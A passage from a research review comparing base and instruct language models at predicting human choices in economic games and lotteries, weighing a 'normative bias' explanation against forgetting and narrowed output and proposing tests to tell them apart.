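All three results would fit the rule that instruct models are better at answering a question with no history, while base models are better at continuing a record of behaviour. Shapira and colleagues instead argue that history gives people reasons to retaliate or build a reputation, and that instruct models fail to expect this. Their games can't separate the two explanations, because each additional round adds both another example of the player's behaviour and another reason to retaliate.

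Lotteries can separate the effect of seeing earlier choices from the effect of retaliation, because a lottery gives nobody a reason to retaliate. A researcher could use the same pairs of models to predict the same lottery choices with and without the participant's earlier choices in the prompt. If the instruct models predict better only when the earlier choices are left out, the record of those choices is the cause. A quick version of this test is to score the first response in each Psych-201 session separately from the later ones.

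The two studies share some data, because Psych-201 includes both the repeated games and the one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used. Researchers could therefore calculate the correlation, accuracy and log-likelihood on identical decisions for the pairs that appear in both studies. Recalculating the log-likelihood after fitting one temperature to each model on separate data would remove the part of the gap caused by overconfidence, leaving the part caused by differences in what the models predict people will do.

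### Normative bias, forgetting or narrowed output

Shapira and colleagues' explanation, which they call a normative bias, is that training on labellers' approval leads the instruct model to predict that everyone will behave in approved ways, such as by cooperating.

The paper supports this with a comparison to game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated with the equilibrium predictions at 0.62. The instruct models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. The instruct model was closer to the equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs.

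But this evidence concerns a different norm from the one in the explanation. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, but a labeller who likes cooperation would presumably prefer that they cooperate. In this game, a shift towards textbook rationality is therefore the opposite of a shift towards behaviour that people approve of. If "normative" covers both, almost any shift would confirm the hypothesis.

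The direction of the errors would be a sharper test. If instruct models predict too much niceness, they should overestimate how often people cooperate after a betrayal or accept a stingy offer. If they predict too much rationality, they should overestimate how often people accept a small sum rather than nothing. Random errors in both directions would count against both versions of the claim.

Forgetting is a less likely explanation for the games. The instruct models improved on simple choices, which counts against it, although learning to answer bare questions could mask a general loss on lotteries. The effect of model size is stronger evidence. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forgot less, but the base models' lead in the games grows with size. The median difference in *r* for bargaining was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with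 14 billion or more.

Centaur is also relevant here, because it shows that further training needn't damage predictions of people. Binz and colleagues tested this model, which had trained on the earlier Psych-101 collection of experiments, on tasks it had never seen. It predicted people better than before that training, with an average *d* of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. What a model trains on evidently matters more than the fact of training. (Describing the participant in the prompt was no substitute. Adding details such as age, nationality and education changed *d* by at most 0.02 in either direction.)

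There is more support for the claim that alignment narrows output in general than for the claim that narrowing is the cause here. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, report that alignment reduces the variety of concepts that models express. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that in one model family, switching from the instruct model in a chat to the base model completing text raised the factual recall score by 0.116, with a gain for every type of fact. It describes the missing facts as "extremely rare" in the instruct model's output, which doesn't mean they are gone. Because the switch changed both the interface and the model, this result can't separate narrowing from forgetting.

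In the games, though, narrowing in the sense of greater certainty can't fully explain the results. It leaves a model's probabilities in the same order, so it shouldn't turn a clear positive correlation into a clear negative one. In bargaining, the correlation for Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.39 in the base model to −0.27 in the instruct model. The instruct model's expectations had changed, and it tended to give higher probabilities of acceptance to the offers that people turned down.

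Shapira and colleagues use "narrowing" in a second sense, taken from the reweighting formula, where training moves probability towards whatever the labellers approved of. This kind of narrowing can change which answer ranks first. They propose it as the mechanism behind the normative bias, so evidence for either the narrowing or the bias is not evidence against the other.

The base models' advantage with history is well established on current evidence, at least for open models of up to 72 billion parameters. A shift in what models predict people will do explains it better than forgetting or greater certainty, but nobody has shown that the shift is towards what labellers approve of. The human data are also harder to interpret because the people in the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games were playing against language models without being told so, and may have been reacting to unusual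 opponents.

Retraining could show whether the base model's knowledge of people survives in the instruct model. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) repeats Centaur's training on several Qwen3 and Llama models. Its main starting point is Qwen3-8B, which it calls a base model, although Shapira and colleagues list it as the instruct version of Qwen3-8B-Base. Running the same training on both would be useful. If the instruct version matched the base version after a few hundred transcripts, it had probably kept the knowledge but stopped using it. If it needed as much data as a model that had never learned about people, forgetting would again be a plausible explanation.
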